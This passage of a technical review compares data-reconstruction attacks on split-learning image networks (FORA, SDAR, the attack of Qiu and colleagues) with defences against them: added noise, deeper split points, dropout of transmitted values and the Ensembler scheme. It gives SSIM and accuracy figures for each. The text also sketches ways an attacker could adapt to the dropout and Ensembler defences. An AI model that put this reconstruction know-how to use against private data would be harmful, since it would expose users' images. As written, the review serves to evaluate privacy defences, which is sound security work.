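Adding noise to the transmitted values more than halved the SSIM and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, though the paper describes the effect of these defences as limited. An attacker with in-domain images might do no better against the noise, since such images hardly improved FORA on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but the paper doesn't report that test.

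Noise worked less well for He, Zhang and Lee in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* (2021), who added it to a network already trained on MNIST. They couldn't get the SSIM below 0.4 without accuracy falling under 95%. In split learning, the network trains with the noise and can adapt to it, which probably explains why noise reduced accuracy so much less there. The attacker in the 2021 paper knew the hidden layers and used no images, so having data similar to the private images didn't matter.

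Keeping more layers on the device doesn't reduce accuracy, but it uses more of the device's computing power and battery. He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because it mixes information from the whole image and usually has fewer outputs than inputs. But the device would then also have to run all the convolutional layers before it, which removes much of the benefit of splitting the network.

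The split depth that stops one attacker may not stop another. With mismatched images, FORA's SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.926 at the first split point to 0.622 at the third and 0.030 at the fourth. The attack by Qiu and colleagues, also with mismatched images, still reached an SSIM of 0.537 at its latest split point with the FFHQ generator, but that attacker knew the hidden layers. SDAR, with in-domain data, kept improving during training even when the server held only 650 of the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues also found that layers with fewer filters leak less because they send fewer values.

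### Dropout on the transmitted values

He and colleagues proposed that the device set a random share of the values to zero before sending them, which networks are redundant enough to tolerate. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the SSIM to below 0.25 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8%. On MNIST, the SSIM also fell below 0.25, with accuracy above 95%.

The test used an attacker who knew the hidden layers and was therefore stronger than one with only out-of-domain images. But that attacker apparently used the ordinary search, which tries to reproduce the zeros along with the real values. An attacker who knows about the defence could ignore the zeros and match only the rest. If a user sends the same image several times, the attacker could also combine the transmissions. When the device removes a random 60% of the values each time, only about 8% are missing from all five of five transmissions.

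Zhu and colleagues tested dropout during training, against a server that used the same dropout in its shadow layers. Even at a dropout rate of 80%, the reconstruction error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, while the network's accuracy on its own training data fell from 96% to 40%. This is a good reason to repeat He and colleagues' test with an attacker who adapts to the defence, but it doesn't refute their results, because Zhu and colleagues' dropout wasn't designed for the transmitted values. Neither team tested dropout with out-of-domain images.

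### Hiding which server networks are in use

*Ensembler* (Liu and Xiong, 2024) exploits the existence of many different shadow layers that can classify images correctly. The server runs ten networks on the values it receives and returns all ten outputs. The device secretly combines between three and five of them and computes the final answer. Beforehand, the owner trains ten complete networks with different noise, then fixes the server's parts and trains new first and last layers for the chosen combination. A penalty keeps the new first layers from resembling those of any one original network.

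A server that trains shadow layers with the wrong combination may still get accurate classifications, but the shadow layers will differ from the real ones. In the tests, the device kept only the first and last layers. The table compares the defence with noise on a single network, and gives the highest SSIM that any of the tested attacks achieved:

| Dataset | Accuracy change with Ensembler | SSIM, noise only | SSIM, Ensembler |
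|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.1% | 0.392 | 0.289 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.3% | 0.456 | 0.264 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | +2.4% | 0.265 | 0.179 |

The changes in accuracy are relative to an unprotected network. The server must also do ten times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, an attack that tried to learn the combination reached an SSIM of 0.056, but attacking each of the ten networks separately and keeping the best result gave the 0.289 in the table. A defender should judge the defence by the higher number.

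Liu and Xiong argue that finding the right combination takes exponentially many attempts, but with ten networks there are only 1,023 combinations, or 210 if the attacker knows that the device uses four. A cloud company could plausibly train a set of shadow layers for each combination and look for the one that gives recognisable images.

The attacker in these tests had images from the private distribution. An attacker with other images would probably do worse with the same method, but could switch to one like FORA, which compares transmitted values without using the server's layers. Hiding the combination wouldn't directly obstruct such an attack, so most of the protection would have to come from the added noise.

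### Defences against stronger reconstruction methods

Defences that worked against older attacks can fail against newer ones. Qiu and colleagues tested three earlier defences at the early split point, where their attack had an SSIM of 0.945 without a defence. NoPeek, which trains the device's layers to make the values less informative about the image, reduced this to 0.785. DISCO, which removes some of the channels, reduced it to 0.922, and a defence based on Siamese networks reduced it to 0.929. Qiu and colleagues don't report how much the defences reduce accuracy, and they used only the generator trained on CelebA.

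They already had a generator trained on FFHQ, so repeating the test with mismatched faces would have taken little extra work. An evaluator of a split MNIST network could make a similar comparison by training the same attack on MNIST, SVHN and Gaussian noise, with and without the defence.
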